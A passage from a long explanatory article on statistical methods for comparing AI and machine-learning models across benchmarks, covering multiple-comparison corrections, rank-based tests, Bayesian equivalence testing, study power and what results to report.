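A ranking of K models compares every pair, so the family of tests includes all K(K − 1)/2 pairs, even those the paper doesn't discuss. Chandrahas corrects for 36 pairs although the paper highlights eight. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) compares eight systems for adapting a language model to many languages. Its table shows only the seven comparisons with the base model, but the Holm correction covers all 28 pairs. Correcting for all pairs keeps the size of the family independent of which systems turn out best, but it is stricter than correcting only for planned comparisons with the base model.

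If the team only wants to know whether new models beat an existing one, comparing K models takes K − 1 tests. In the six-model study, Bonferroni requires a gap of 2.8 points for these five tests, compared with 3.2 for all fifteen pairs. Dunnett's method, the counterpart of Tukey's for comparisons with a baseline, is a little more powerful than Bonferroni. The team has to choose the baseline in advance. If it tests A against the other five because A had the highest score, the choice of comparisons depends on the data, and the correction has to cover all fifteen pairs. Goeman and Solari give the same warning about choosing primary hypotheses.

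**Neighbours in the ranking.** Kotawala corrects for two families of comparisons, the K − 1 neighbouring pairs and all pairs. The scores determine which models are neighbours, so the union bound over K − 1 tests doesn't strictly apply, even though the rule for choosing pairs is fixed in advance. Among the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine neighbouring gaps were too small to detect reliably with the 12,032 questions, whether Kotawala corrected for nine pairs or 45.

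**Several metrics.** CADENGBENCH, by Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026), in *CADENGBENCH*, tests whether eight models can write programs for computer-aided design. For each metric, they compared all 28 pairs with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where one model passes and the other fails, and applied Holm within the metric:

| Metric | Significant pairs out of 28 |
|---|---|
| The program runs and produces a valid solid | 17 |
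| The part meets the engineering requirements | 18 |
| Changing a parameter changes the part correctly | 16 |
| The model edits an existing part correctly | 12 |
| The part behaves like the reference in a physics simulation | 0 |

The leading model did not differ significantly from the runner-up on any of the first three metrics. The zero in the last row is weak evidence that the models are equal, because that comparison uses only the parts for which the simulation could run, and those parts are few and differ between models.

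Singh and colleagues write that the Holm correction controls false discoveries, but it controls the stricter family-wise error rate, separately for each metric. Across five metrics, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 25%. That is acceptable if each metric supports its own conclusion. A claim that a model beats another on at least one metric needs a single family of all 140 tests, since each pair of models is tested on five metrics. A claim that it beats another on every metric needs no correction across metrics, because the claim is wrong only if there is a false positive on a metric where the model has no real advantage.

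**Unreported runs.** Tests that a paper leaves out also count as comparisons. Suppose a team trains ten variants that are no better than the baseline and reports only the best. The chance that at least one looks significantly better at the usual threshold can be as high as 1 − 0.975^10 = 22%. Readers can't correct for this unless they know there were ten variants. Arawjo gives an example in which the number of comparisons grows unnoticed. Eight models with five prompts each make 40 combinations, which form 780 pairs. If the question is only about models, a team can average over the prompts first and test 28 pairs.

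Kotawala points out that each model joining a public leaderboard adds a comparison with every existing entry, so the family of comparisons has no final size. Kotawala applies an anytime-valid test, which remains correct however often someone checks the result as questions accumulate. On MMLU-Pro, this test multiplies the required number of questions by 2.15 and leaves five of the nine gaps between neighbouring models unresolved instead of four. But public benchmarks usually keep their questions and add models, and the anytime-valid threshold for one pair does not correct for a growing number of pairs.

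The union bound permits unequal shares of the total error rate. A leaderboard could allow the first new model an error rate of 0.025, the next 0.0125 and so on, and the total would never exceed 0.05. The tenth model would have only about 0.00005 to divide among all its comparisons, so the scheme soon becomes impractical. It also couldn't correct for developers who tried many versions on the same questions before submitting one. Testing on new questions is a better remedy, because no one has selected a model for its luck on them.

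### The case against correction

*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that researchers often control the family-wise error rate when they aren't making the kind of claim it applies to. It applies to a joint claim, such as "at least one of these models differs from the baseline". Testing other models doesn't change the 5% false-positive rate of the test of A against B. The paper therefore argues that a researcher who draws a separate conclusion about each pair should keep the 0.05 threshold for each test.

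Uncorrected p-values are right for a comparison that the team chose beforehand, and for a table that reports every result and highlights none. They are not valid when a comparison is highlighted because of its result. Among fifteen pairs of equally good models, the smallest p-value falls below 0.05 in about 37% of studies, and a headline about the winner reports a pair selected in this way. Most benchmark papers draw attention to the top of the table, so they need a correction.

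Another objection is that corrections make tests miss real differences. If one model in the six-model study were truly 2.5 points better than another, an uncorrected test would detect the difference about two thirds of the time, and a Bonferroni-corrected test about a quarter of the time. For a team choosing between two models that cost the same, missing the better one may be as bad as picking one that is no better. An estimated gap with its confidence interval is more useful to that team than a corrected yes-or-no answer.

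Some Bayesian statisticians prefer shrinkage, which changes the estimates instead of the threshold. The analyst treats the true model averages as draws from a normal distribution and pulls every estimate towards the overall average. In the six-model study, the averages have a variance of 2.70, of which noise alone would produce 0.525, so about 1 − 0.525/2.70 = 81% of the variance reflects real differences between models. Shrinkage multiplies every gap by 0.81. A's lead over B falls from 1.7 points to 1.4, and its lead over F from 4.8 to 3.9. The standard error of a gap also falls, from 1.02 to 0.92.

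The 95% interval for a shrunken gap excludes zero when the original gap is at least 2.2 points, which is again true of six pairs. Shrinkage is therefore hardly stricter than an uncorrected test when the models clearly differ, but it becomes stricter when they seem more alike. If their averages varied only 1.5 times as much as noise predicts, the multiplier would be one third and the original gap would have to be at least 3.5 points, more than Bonferroni requires.

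Shrinkage doesn't guarantee a 5% family-wise error rate. Its results also depend on the assumption that the true averages follow a normal distribution, whose variance must be estimated from six numbers. A weak baseline distorts shrinkage as it does the omnibus test. If F had scored 50 instead of 73.2, the estimated spread between models would be large enough to raise the multiplier to 0.995. The five close models would then get almost no protection from chance differences.

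## Rank-based comparison across many datasets

The t-test on dataset averages, the mixed-effects model and Tukey's method all average the score gaps between models across datasets, so they count a one-point gap in accuracy equally on every dataset. That is doubtful when the models score between 97% and 99% on one dataset and between 40% and 70% on another, and it makes no sense when the datasets use different metrics. Rank-based tests rely mainly on the order of the models on each dataset.

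Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, made rank-based comparison the standard approach in machine learning. Demšar surveyed five years of papers from a leading conference and found that pairwise t-tests were almost the only significance tests in use, rarely corrected for the number of pairs. The rank-based tests Demšar recommended, like the t-test on dataset averages, reduce each model's results on a dataset to one score and treat the datasets as the independent units.

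### Two models: the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two models. In the six-model study, the average gaps between A and B on the eight datasets were 5.1, −1.8, 3.9, 0.4, 4.6, −2.5, 2.2 and 1.7 points.

1. Rank the gaps by absolute size, so that 0.4 gets rank 1 and 5.1 gets rank 8.
2. Add up the ranks of the gaps that favour each model. B leads by 1.8 (rank 3) and 2.5 (rank 5), so B's sum is 8 and A's is 28.
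3. Find how often chance would produce so small a sum if every gap were equally likely to favour either model. Of the 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of signs, 25 give B a sum of 8 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 50/256 = 0.20.

The t-test gave a p-value of 0.13. It has more power than the Wilcoxon test when the gaps follow a normal distribution, but outliers affect it more. If A's largest lead were 30 points instead of 5.1, A's average lead would grow from 1.7 points to 4.8, yet the t-test's p-value would rise to 0.23 because the outlier inflates the standard error. The Wilcoxon p-value would stay at 0.20.

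The Wilcoxon test still assumes that a larger gap on one dataset means more than a smaller gap on another, and that the gaps are symmetric around their median. The sign test drops both assumptions and just counts wins. A wins on six of the eight datasets, which gives p = 0.29. With eight datasets, the sign test needs eight wins for significance. (Demšar's table lists seven, but its values are one-sided. Seven wins give a two-sided p-value of 0.07.)

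Demšar compared the tests on real classifiers by repeatedly drawing ten datasets from a collection of forty. The Wilcoxon test almost always gave lower p-values than the t-test, which suggests that the differences between classifiers were often far from normally distributed. Because nobody knows which of those classifiers truly differed, the experiment can measure how often each test rejects the null hypothesis but not how often its conclusion is correct.

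With eight datasets, Wilcoxon tests on all fifteen pairs of models cannot produce a significant result after Holm's correction. The smallest possible p-value is 2/256 = 0.0078, when one model beats the other on every dataset, but Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0033. At least ten datasets are needed, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.002.

### More than two models: Friedman, Nemenyi and the critical difference

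The Friedman test is a rank-based omnibus test. On each dataset, the analyst ranks the models from 1 for the best to 6 for the worst, with tied models sharing the average of their ranks, and then averages each model's ranks over the datasets. Suppose the six-model study gives:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 1.75 | 2.875 | 3.375 | 3.875 | 4.125 | 5 |

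If the models were equally good, each average would be close to 3.5. For k models and N datasets, the test statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × (sum of squared average ranks − k(k + 1)²/4),

which is 96/42 × (79.75 − 73.5) = 14.3. With k − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, p is 0.014. Demšar prefers a version by Iman and Davenport, because the original is too conservative:

F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²) = 7 × 14.3 / (40 − 14.3) = 3.9.

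With 5 and 35 degrees of freedom, p is 0.007. The ordinary F-test on the scores gave 0.001. The two kinds of test usually lead to the same conclusion. In a comparison Friedman published in 1940, they agreed about significance at the 0.05 level on 50 of 56 problems.

If the omnibus test is significant, the Nemenyi test, the rank counterpart of Tukey's method, compares every pair. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks differ by at least the critical difference,

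q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N)).

For six models at the 0.05 level, q is 2.85, so the critical difference is 2.85 × √(42/48) = 2.67 ranks, where the largest possible difference is 5. Only A and F, which are 3.25 ranks apart, differ significantly. Tukey's method found four significant pairs in the same study.

A critical-difference diagram places each model at its average rank on a line and draws a bar across every group of models that the test can't separate. Here one bar would cover A to E and another B to F. A shared bar does not mean the models are equal. Models B to E lie under both bars, and Demšar points out that it would be nonsense to conclude that they belong to both groups. The data are insufficient to show which group they belong to.

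With few datasets, hardly any pair can reach the critical difference. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares seven methods on six datasets, so the average ranks of two methods must differ by 3.68 out of a possible 6. In Demšar's example, which compares four versions of a decision-tree algorithm on 14 datasets, the Friedman test was significant but no pairwise difference was. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) describes the pairwise test as typically underpowered, because its built-in correction grows with the number of algorithms. A study would need 57 datasets to bring the critical difference for six models down to one rank.

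Average ranks are also often close together. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026), seven algorithms had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.88. By Demšar's formula, even the best and worst would differ significantly only with 36 or more datasets. Benchmark design shifted average ranks with a standard deviation of about 0.34, and most of the algorithms came first under at least one design. The paper estimates that reducing this instability to 0.2 would take about 200 datasets, and 0.2 is still close to the average gap of 0.25 between neighbours in the ranking.

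### Hypotheses that constrain one another

Shaffer's refinement of Holm's method uses the fact that some combinations of true and false null hypotheses are impossible: if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, applied it to rank tests, along with a more powerful procedure by Bergmann and Hommel:

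1. List every way in which the models could fall into groups of equals. Each grouping gives a set of null hypotheses that could all be true while the rest are false. Six models give 202 such sets, out of 32,768 combinations of the fifteen hypotheses.
2. In each set, multiply the smallest p-value by the number of hypotheses in the set.
3. The adjusted p-value of a pair is the largest of these products among the sets that contain the pair.

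García and Herrera compared five classifiers on 30 datasets. The uncorrected p-value for naive Bayes against CN2, a rule-learning algorithm, was 0.0247. The hypothesis that these two perform equally is hardest to reject when they are grouped with the decision tree C4.5 and all three are assumed equal. This grouping contains three pairwise hypotheses, with p-values of 0.0128, 0.0247 and 0.81, so the adjusted p-value is three times the smallest, or 3 × 0.0128 = 0.038. Holm's method would give 0.074.

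García and Herrera found four of the ten pairs significant with the Nemenyi test (dividing 0.05 by the number of pairs), five with Holm, six with Shaffer and eight with Bergmann–Hommel. They advise against the Nemenyi test and encourage Shaffer's method for general use. They reserve Bergmann–Hommel for cases where the differences are small, because the number of sets of hypotheses it must check grows quickly, reaching 21,146 for nine models. The procedure is still manageable for seven models, and *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) uses it to compare all 21 pairs.

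### When a third model changes the result

A model's average rank depends on every other model in the study. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show how this can distort a comparison of two models. In their example, A and B each win on ten of 20 datasets, by the same margin:

| Model | Accuracy on datasets 1–10 | Accuracy on datasets 11–20 | Average rank |
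|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 (5th) | 80 (3rd) | 4.0 |
| B | 80 (1st) | 50 (4th) | 2.5 |
| C | 55 (4th) | 45 (5th) | 4.5 |
| D | 60 (3rd) | 85 (2nd) | 2.5 |
| E | 65 (2nd) | 90 (1st) | 1.5 |

A paired test on A and B alone gives p = 1. With C, D and E in the study, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so B is significantly better than A. B ranks four places above A on the datasets where it wins, because C, D and E all fall between them, but only one place below A where it loses, because no models fall between them.

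A team could produce the same effect by including weaker variants of its own new model. The variants tend to rank between the new model and a rival when the new model wins, and below both when it loses. With three such variants and an even split of wins, the new model would average 1.5 ranks ahead of the rival.

The other models in a comparison can also hide a real difference between two models. Suppose B beats A on about 86% of datasets, while C, D and E are far better than both. A and B then take the last two places, so their ranks differ by only one on each dataset. But the test's variance formula assumes that all orderings of the five models are equally likely, which makes the variance five times larger than for two models. With 20 datasets and no correction for multiple tests, B would have to beat A on every one for the difference to be significant. In their simulation, the rank test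 detected the difference 4.6% of the time, compared with 94% for a sign test on A and B alone.

The choice of pool can also change the result for real classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with hidden naive Bayes, a refinement of it, on 54 datasets, in ten pools of four classifiers. The average-rank test found a significant difference between the two in seven pools but not in the other three, while the Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.0002 in every pool. Shaffer's and Bergmann–Hommel's procedures don't remove this dependence on the pool if their p-values come from average ranks, as in García and Herrera's study.

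Leaderboards that rank by average position have the same weakness even without a significance test. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on each MMLU subject by their average position on accuracy, speed and answer length. On one subject, adding Llama-2 reversed the order of Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5, and they found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. Deciding each pair by majority vote among the criteria avoids this, but can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, implies that any rule for combining rankings that always avoids both problems has some other serious defect.

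### Tests that use only the two models

Benavoli and colleagues recommend a Wilcoxon or sign test for each pair of models, with a correction such as Holm's. The other models then don't affect a pair's uncorrected p-value, but they can still affect whether the difference is declared significant. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) combined four time-series classifiers with 3,876 different sets of four others. After Holm's correction, the same four classifiers showed four different patterns of significant pairs, depending on which others were included.

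The instability of average ranks is more serious than that of Holm's correction because it changes the measured difference between A and B. Under Holm's correction, the evidence stays the same and only the threshold moves, because the study makes a different number of claims. A reader who has the uncorrected p-values and the number of tests can redo the correction.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues go further and drop the correction. For each pair of models, their Multiple Comparison Matrix shows the average difference in score, the number of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. Adding or removing other models doesn't change a pair's results, but the matrix orders models by average score, which brings back the problem of incomparable scales. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues want readers to treat the p-values as descriptions of the benchmark, yet by default the software prints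 results with p below 0.05 in bold. In their example with five classifiers on 108 datasets, eight of the ten pairs are bold, but only six would be with Holm's correction. Without the bold type, the matrix would be a sound way to report every comparison.

### Bayesian tests and practical equivalence

None of these tests can show that two models are about equally good. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and colleagues (2016) argue that researchers should abandon significance tests, partly for this reason. They define a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, and calculate the probability that the difference between two models lies below, inside or above it. For classifiers, they use one percentage point of accuracy in either direction.

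The Bayesian signed-rank test assigns random weights to the datasets many thousands of times. In each draw, it averages the two gaps in every pair of datasets and finds the weighted share of these averages that fall below −1 point, between −1 and 1, and above 1. The probability of each outcome is the proportion of draws in which its range has the largest share. The prior counts as half a dataset with a gap of zero.

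On 54 datasets, the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference between a decision tree called J48 and a slightly modified version of it (the p-value rounds to 0.000). The gaps between them were consistent but tiny, and the Bayesian test gave a probability of 1.000 that the two are practically equivalent. For two refinements of naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon p-value was 0.65, which by itself could mean either equivalence or too little data. The Bayesian test gave a probability of 0.96 that they are practically equivalent.

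For A and B in the six-model study, a Bayesian version of the t-test with a flat prior gives a 74% probability that A leads by more than one point on average, 24% that the two are within a point of each other, and 2% that B leads by more than a point. These probabilities are more useful than p = 0.13 to someone choosing between the two models.

The limits of the region are a judgement, and *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) acknowledges that no choice is uniquely correct. A one-point improvement is small at 60% accuracy, but going from 98% to 99% halves the errors. The analyst should therefore set the limits before seeing the results.

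*Time for a Change* limits false alarms with the region of practical equivalence instead of a correction for multiple tests. In the six-model study, a team that required a 95% probability of a lead above one point would need to observe a lead of about 2.7 points, compared with 2.1 for an uncorrected test and 3.1 for Tukey's method. False alarms become rarer with more datasets, because the observed gap between two equally good models shrinks towards zero while the limit stays at one point.

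### Ranks or scores

Ranks lose the size of the differences. A model that wins by 0.1 points on 30 datasets and loses by 40 points on ten has the better average rank of the two. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, call this magnitude-blindness and propose multiplying each rank by

(best score − worst score) / (model's score − worst score),

so that the best model has a weight of 1 and the weight grows as a model approaches the worst score. But the best and worst scores come from the pool. If three models score 80, 78 and 70, the second has a weight of 10/8 = 1.25. Adding a baseline that scores 30 reduces the weight to 50/48 = 1.04, although the 2-point gap is unchanged.

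The significance threshold in MARS is also questionable. In one simulation, method A has a true accuracy of 92% and method D 85%, with independent noise of 2 points for each method on each of 40 datasets. The average gap has a standard error of 0.45 points, so the true 7-point gap is more than 15 standard errors, yet the difference is not significant under MARS. Rajabinasab and colleagues defend this by arguing that the two methods could occasionally swap places on a dataset, but that is weak evidence about which is better on average.

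Whether A will win on a particular new dataset is a separate question, as *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) points out. In the six-model study, the gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 2.8 points across datasets. Even if A's true average lead were exactly 1.7 points, B would win on about 27% of new datasets.

Ranking also discards the variation between seeds. If two models are truly equal on a dataset, seed noise decides which ranks higher, and the Friedman test counts the difference as a full rank. A mixed-effects model separates seed noise from the interaction between model and dataset. *Time for a Change* shows that losing this variation can matter. In its comparison of the classifier AODE with the decision tree J48, the signed-rank test gave a 91% probability that AODE is practically better. A hierarchical model that also used the variation between cross-validation runs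 within each dataset gave a 46% probability that AODE is practically better and a 51% probability that the two are practically equivalent.

The Friedman test also needs a score for every model on every dataset, whereas a mixed-effects model can use an incomplete table of scores. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues had to leave out four datasets because some classifiers had no published results on them.

Ranks are safer when scores are not comparable across datasets. A random-intercept model assumes that the gaps between models vary by the same amount on every dataset, so one dataset with very large gaps can dominate both the averages and the noise estimate. Converting accuracies to log-odds reduces the problem for pass/fail scores, but it doesn't put accuracy and translation quality on a common scale.

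Rank-based averages also seem harder to manipulate by training on test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, 2026) calculated how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard a developer would have to train on to put a given model at the top of a leaderboard of 4,507 models. The median was 22 tasks if the leaderboard used the average share of other models beaten, and 13 if it used average accuracy. The first measure gives the same order as average rank when there are no ties.

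The mixed-effects model is the better choice for the six-model study, which has only eight datasets and uses accuracy on all of them. Its assumptions are plausible for this study, and the rank tests have too little power to detect any difference except the one between the best and worst models. With 50 or more datasets and metrics that differ between them, Wilcoxon tests with a multiple-comparison correction would be safer, and their lower power would matter less. There is no good reason to base the pairwise tests on average ranks in either case.

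## Planning and reporting a benchmark study

With eight datasets, the six-model study can't settle whether A is better than B, whichever test the team uses, because the gap is 1.7 points and its standard error is 1.02. The team could have estimated that standard error before running the study, since it depends only on the numbers of datasets and seeds and on variances it could get from a pilot study or earlier publications.

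### More seeds or more datasets

For G datasets and m seeds per dataset, the variance of the average gap between two models is (V₁ + V₂/m)/G. In the example, V₁ = 8 is the variance of the gap across datasets, and V₂ = 2 is its variance across seeds on one dataset. Unlimited seeds on the same eight datasets would lower the standard error only from 1.02 to 1.00. Sixteen datasets with five seeds each would lower it to 0.72.

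A new dataset often costs more than a new seed, because someone has to find, clean and check it. Suppose that preparing a dataset costs as much as r seeds, where one seed means training every model once. The total cost is G(r + m), and multiplying it by the variance gives

(V₁ + V₂/m)(r + m) = V₁r + V₂ + V₁m + V₂r/m.

G has dropped out, so the best number of seeds per dataset is the same for any budget. The expression is smallest at

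m = √(r × V₂/V₁).

Here V₂/V₁ is 1/4, so the best number of seeds per dataset, m, is half the square root of r. Five seeds per dataset would be the best choice only if preparing a dataset took as many resources as running 100 seeds. If it takes as many as running four, one seed per dataset is enough.

The same reasoning applies to language models that answer each question several times. Miller considers a benchmark whose questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance between answers to the same question averages 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. If the model answers without reasoning first, the evaluator can skip the repeats and score the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

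Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove this noise without repeated sampling, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. For example, on true-or-false questions, a model that was right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another becomes always right on the first and always wrong on the second. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which is the total variance of a single answer at the normal setting, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

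Running each task several times is worthwhile when a study makes claims about consistency. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, points out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may fail on the same tasks every time, which its developers can fix, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. The researchers ran every task five times to tell these cases apart, which they could not have done by running more tasks once each.

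### The smallest detectable difference

The smallest detectable difference is the true gap that a study would find significant with a chosen probability, usually 80%. If the true gap were exactly at the significance threshold, noise would push the observed gap below it half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes a further 0.85 standard errors or so:

smallest detectable difference ≈ (multiplier for significance + 0.85) × standard error.

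In the six-model study, the multiplier is 2.03 for one planned comparison and 3.15 for fifteen comparisons with Bonferroni's correction. The table applies the formula to several designs with the same variances.

| Datasets | Seeds per dataset | Training runs per model | Standard error | Smallest detectable gap, one planned pair | Smallest detectable gap, all 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 1.02 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
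| 8 | 20 | 160 | 1.01 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 5 | 80 | 0.72 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The team would need about 28 datasets, with one seed each, to detect a true gap of 1.7 points between A and B in a single planned comparison. That is 28 training runs per model, fewer than the 40 it used. It would need about 51 datasets to detect the same gap while testing all fifteen pairs.

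Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. If A's true lead were 1.7 points, the study would find it significant only when the observed lead exceeded 2.1 points, which would happen about 36% of the time. The significant estimates would average about 2.8 points, over 60% too large, so a reader who saw only significant results would overestimate the gap.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that underpowered experiments were common in language processing. On several tasks in GLUE, a popular set of language benchmarks, the test sets were too small for most comparisons with the best published models. In machine translation, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gave about a 75% chance of detecting a one-point difference in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

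For language models, Miller estimates that an evaluation needs 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time, and advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. This estimate uses a paired variance of 1/9, which should be 1/12. The correction lowers the requirement to about 730 questions under the same assumptions. In Miller's invented comparison of two models that score around 85% on the 164 problems of HumanEval, the paired standard error is 2.1 points, so the smallest detectable difference is about 6 points. Top-ranked models can still be too close to separate on larger tests, as Kotawala's results for MMLU-Pro showed.

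These calculations depend on variances that the team must estimate beforehand. A variance estimated from a pilot with a few datasets can be badly wrong, so it is safer to plan for a value towards the upper end of its confidence interval.

### What to report

Readers should be able to check each decision described in the earlier sections. For a study like the running example, this requires reporting eight items.

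1. The claim and the population it covers. The standard error of the gap between A and B is 1.02 for datasets of this kind and 0.22 for these eight, so nobody can judge an interval without knowing which claim it supports.
2. The independent unit and the count at every level: six models, eight datasets, five seeds, and the number of test questions in each dataset. Miller recommends printing the number of questions, and the number of groups if the questions come in groups, next to the scores.
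3. The paired differences with their intervals. In the example, each model's average has a standard error of 3.61 points, so the error bars of A and F overlap heavily even though the 4.8-point gap between them is clearly significant. Miller also suggests printing the correlation between two models' scores, from which a reader can calculate the standard error of their difference.
4. The regression formula in full and the method for the degrees of freedom. "A mixed-effects model with datasets as random effects" could describe a regression with or without the model-by-dataset intercept, and the two give very different standard errors.
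5. The estimated variances. The next team needs them to plan its own study, and an estimate of exactly zero for the model-by-dataset term warns readers that the standard error may be too small.
6. The family of tests, its size, and both raw and adjusted p-values. A reader who cares about only one of the fifteen pairs, or who prefers another correction, can then redo the adjustment.
7. Which comparisons the team planned before seeing results, and how many variants it trained but left out.
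8. The score on every question and the analysis code.

The planned comparisons in the seventh item are most convincing if the team recorded them in a dated document before the experiment. But planning doesn't protect a team from choosing the wrong unit. Ahmadian had fixed the test on 90 pairs in advance, and that test still overstated the evidence. In such a case the team should publish both the planned analysis and the corrected one, as Ahmadian did.

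*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) follows much of this advice in testing whether fine-tuning makes models behave worse. Two of its tests have 30 questions each, with six paraphrases per question, for 180 prompts per test. Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit because answers to paraphrases are correlated. After a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan continued with the two that had shifted most clearly. Because that choice depended on the data, Kaplan wrote new questions for both and reported results only from the new questions.

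Kaplan also compared two independent samples from the same model, which should show no difference. This null test takes little effort and catches many mistakes, but it would miss the main error in the six-model study. Two sets of runs of model A have the same strengths and weaknesses on every dataset, so the gap between them varies across datasets only through seed noise. The pooled test on 40 differences would pass the null test and still give false positives 34% of the time when comparing A with B.

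### A poor results paragraph and a good one

A typical results paragraph for the six-model study might read:

> We evaluated six models on eight datasets with five seeds each. Model A had the highest average accuracy (78.0%) and significantly outperformed all five other models (paired t-tests, n = 40, p < 0.05 after Bonferroni correction).

The arithmetic is right, and the team corrected for fifteen tests, but n = 40 counts seeds as if they were separate datasets. With one average per dataset, the p-value for A's lead over B is 0.13. The paragraph also doesn't give the size of any gap, so a reader can't tell that A's lead over B is less than half its lead over F.

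A better version takes more space:

> We compared six models on eight datasets. Our claims are about datasets of this kind, so the dataset is the independent unit. We trained each model five times per dataset (240 scores) and fitted score ~ model + (1 | dataset) + (1 | dataset:model) by REML. The estimated variances were 100 between datasets, 4 for combinations of model and dataset, and 1 between seeds. Before training, we planned to test all fifteen pairs with Satterthwaite's degrees of freedom (35) and Bonferroni's correction. A had the highest average accuracy, 78.0%. It led F by 4.8 points (95% interval corrected for fifteen comparisons: 1.6 to 8.0; p < 0.001 before and after correction) and E by 3.5 points (0.3 to 6.7; raw p = 0.0017, adjusted p = 0.025). No other pair differed significantly. A led B by 1.7 points (−1.5 to 4.9; raw p = 0.11, adjusted p = 1), so we cannot tell from this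 study which is better. The appendix lists all fifteen pairs, and we have published our code and the result for every question.

Tukey's method would have made two more pairs significant, A–D and B–F. Its threshold for comparing all pairs in a balanced table is always lower than Bonferroni's, so a team that trusts the equal-variance assumption should plan to use Tukey's method instead.

### Publishing the score on every question

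If a study publishes only average scores, nobody else can calculate paired differences between its models on individual questions, which is why Chandrahas had to reconstruct the results for MMLU. Mandujano Reyes could run paired tests on MMLU-Pro because its developers had released each model's answer to every question.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluation can't become a rigorous science without question-level data. Their repository, OpenEval, holds more than 8 million responses and scores for over 225,000 questions from 64 benchmarks. Their main concern is whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure. On some MMLU questions, for example, they found that models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models. Such questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key.

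They analysed 1,000 questions from bAbI, a test of simple deduction with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. The questions fell into three clusters that closely matched the animal in the correct answer, which suggests that some models were partly choosing favourite animals instead of reasoning. If so, questions with the same answer are not independent, and a standard error that treats them as independent may be too small. The benchmark does not label these groups, so an analyst could find them only in the individual results.

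One objection is that published test questions end up in training data, so some researchers propose encrypting benchmarks or restricting access to them. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favours those who already have access, and that open results help others detect contamination. Researchers can keep the questions private and still publish a table with a code number for each question, its group, and a 1 or 0 for each model, which is enough for every paired or clustered analysis. If each dataset in the six-model study had 1,000 questions, the table would have 240,000 entries.

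### What the official guidance covers

Official advice on benchmark statistics is recent and mostly concerns the uncertainty of a single model's score. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes it as voluntary practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The agency has moved on to other kinds of evaluation, and its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a new draft for comment in late November.

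The Princeton letter goes through the practices in the draft of 800-2. According to the letter, NIST identifies two sources of variation in a score, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test questions. It advises evaluators to consider reporting results for individual questions as well as averages, and describes the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. None of the statistical advice that the letter describes is about paired differences or the number of tests. The letter is mainly about reliability, though, so it may not mention everything in the draft. (A separate NIST report, by Keller and colleagues, covers regression models for scores.)

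The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft and is for outside evaluators who test models with existing benchmarks. The network includes government institutes from ten members, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The UK's AI Security Institute announced the guidance in July in its post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network recommends a power analysis to choose the number of questions, several trials per question, standard errors or intervals with every result, and full logs. It also describes preregistration, which means fixing the methods before collecting data, as best practice.

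The network treats the interpretation of results as out of scope, and its guidance does not cover paired differences or corrections for multiple tests. An evaluator could follow all of the guidance and still compare twenty models using 190 uncorrected pairwise tests.

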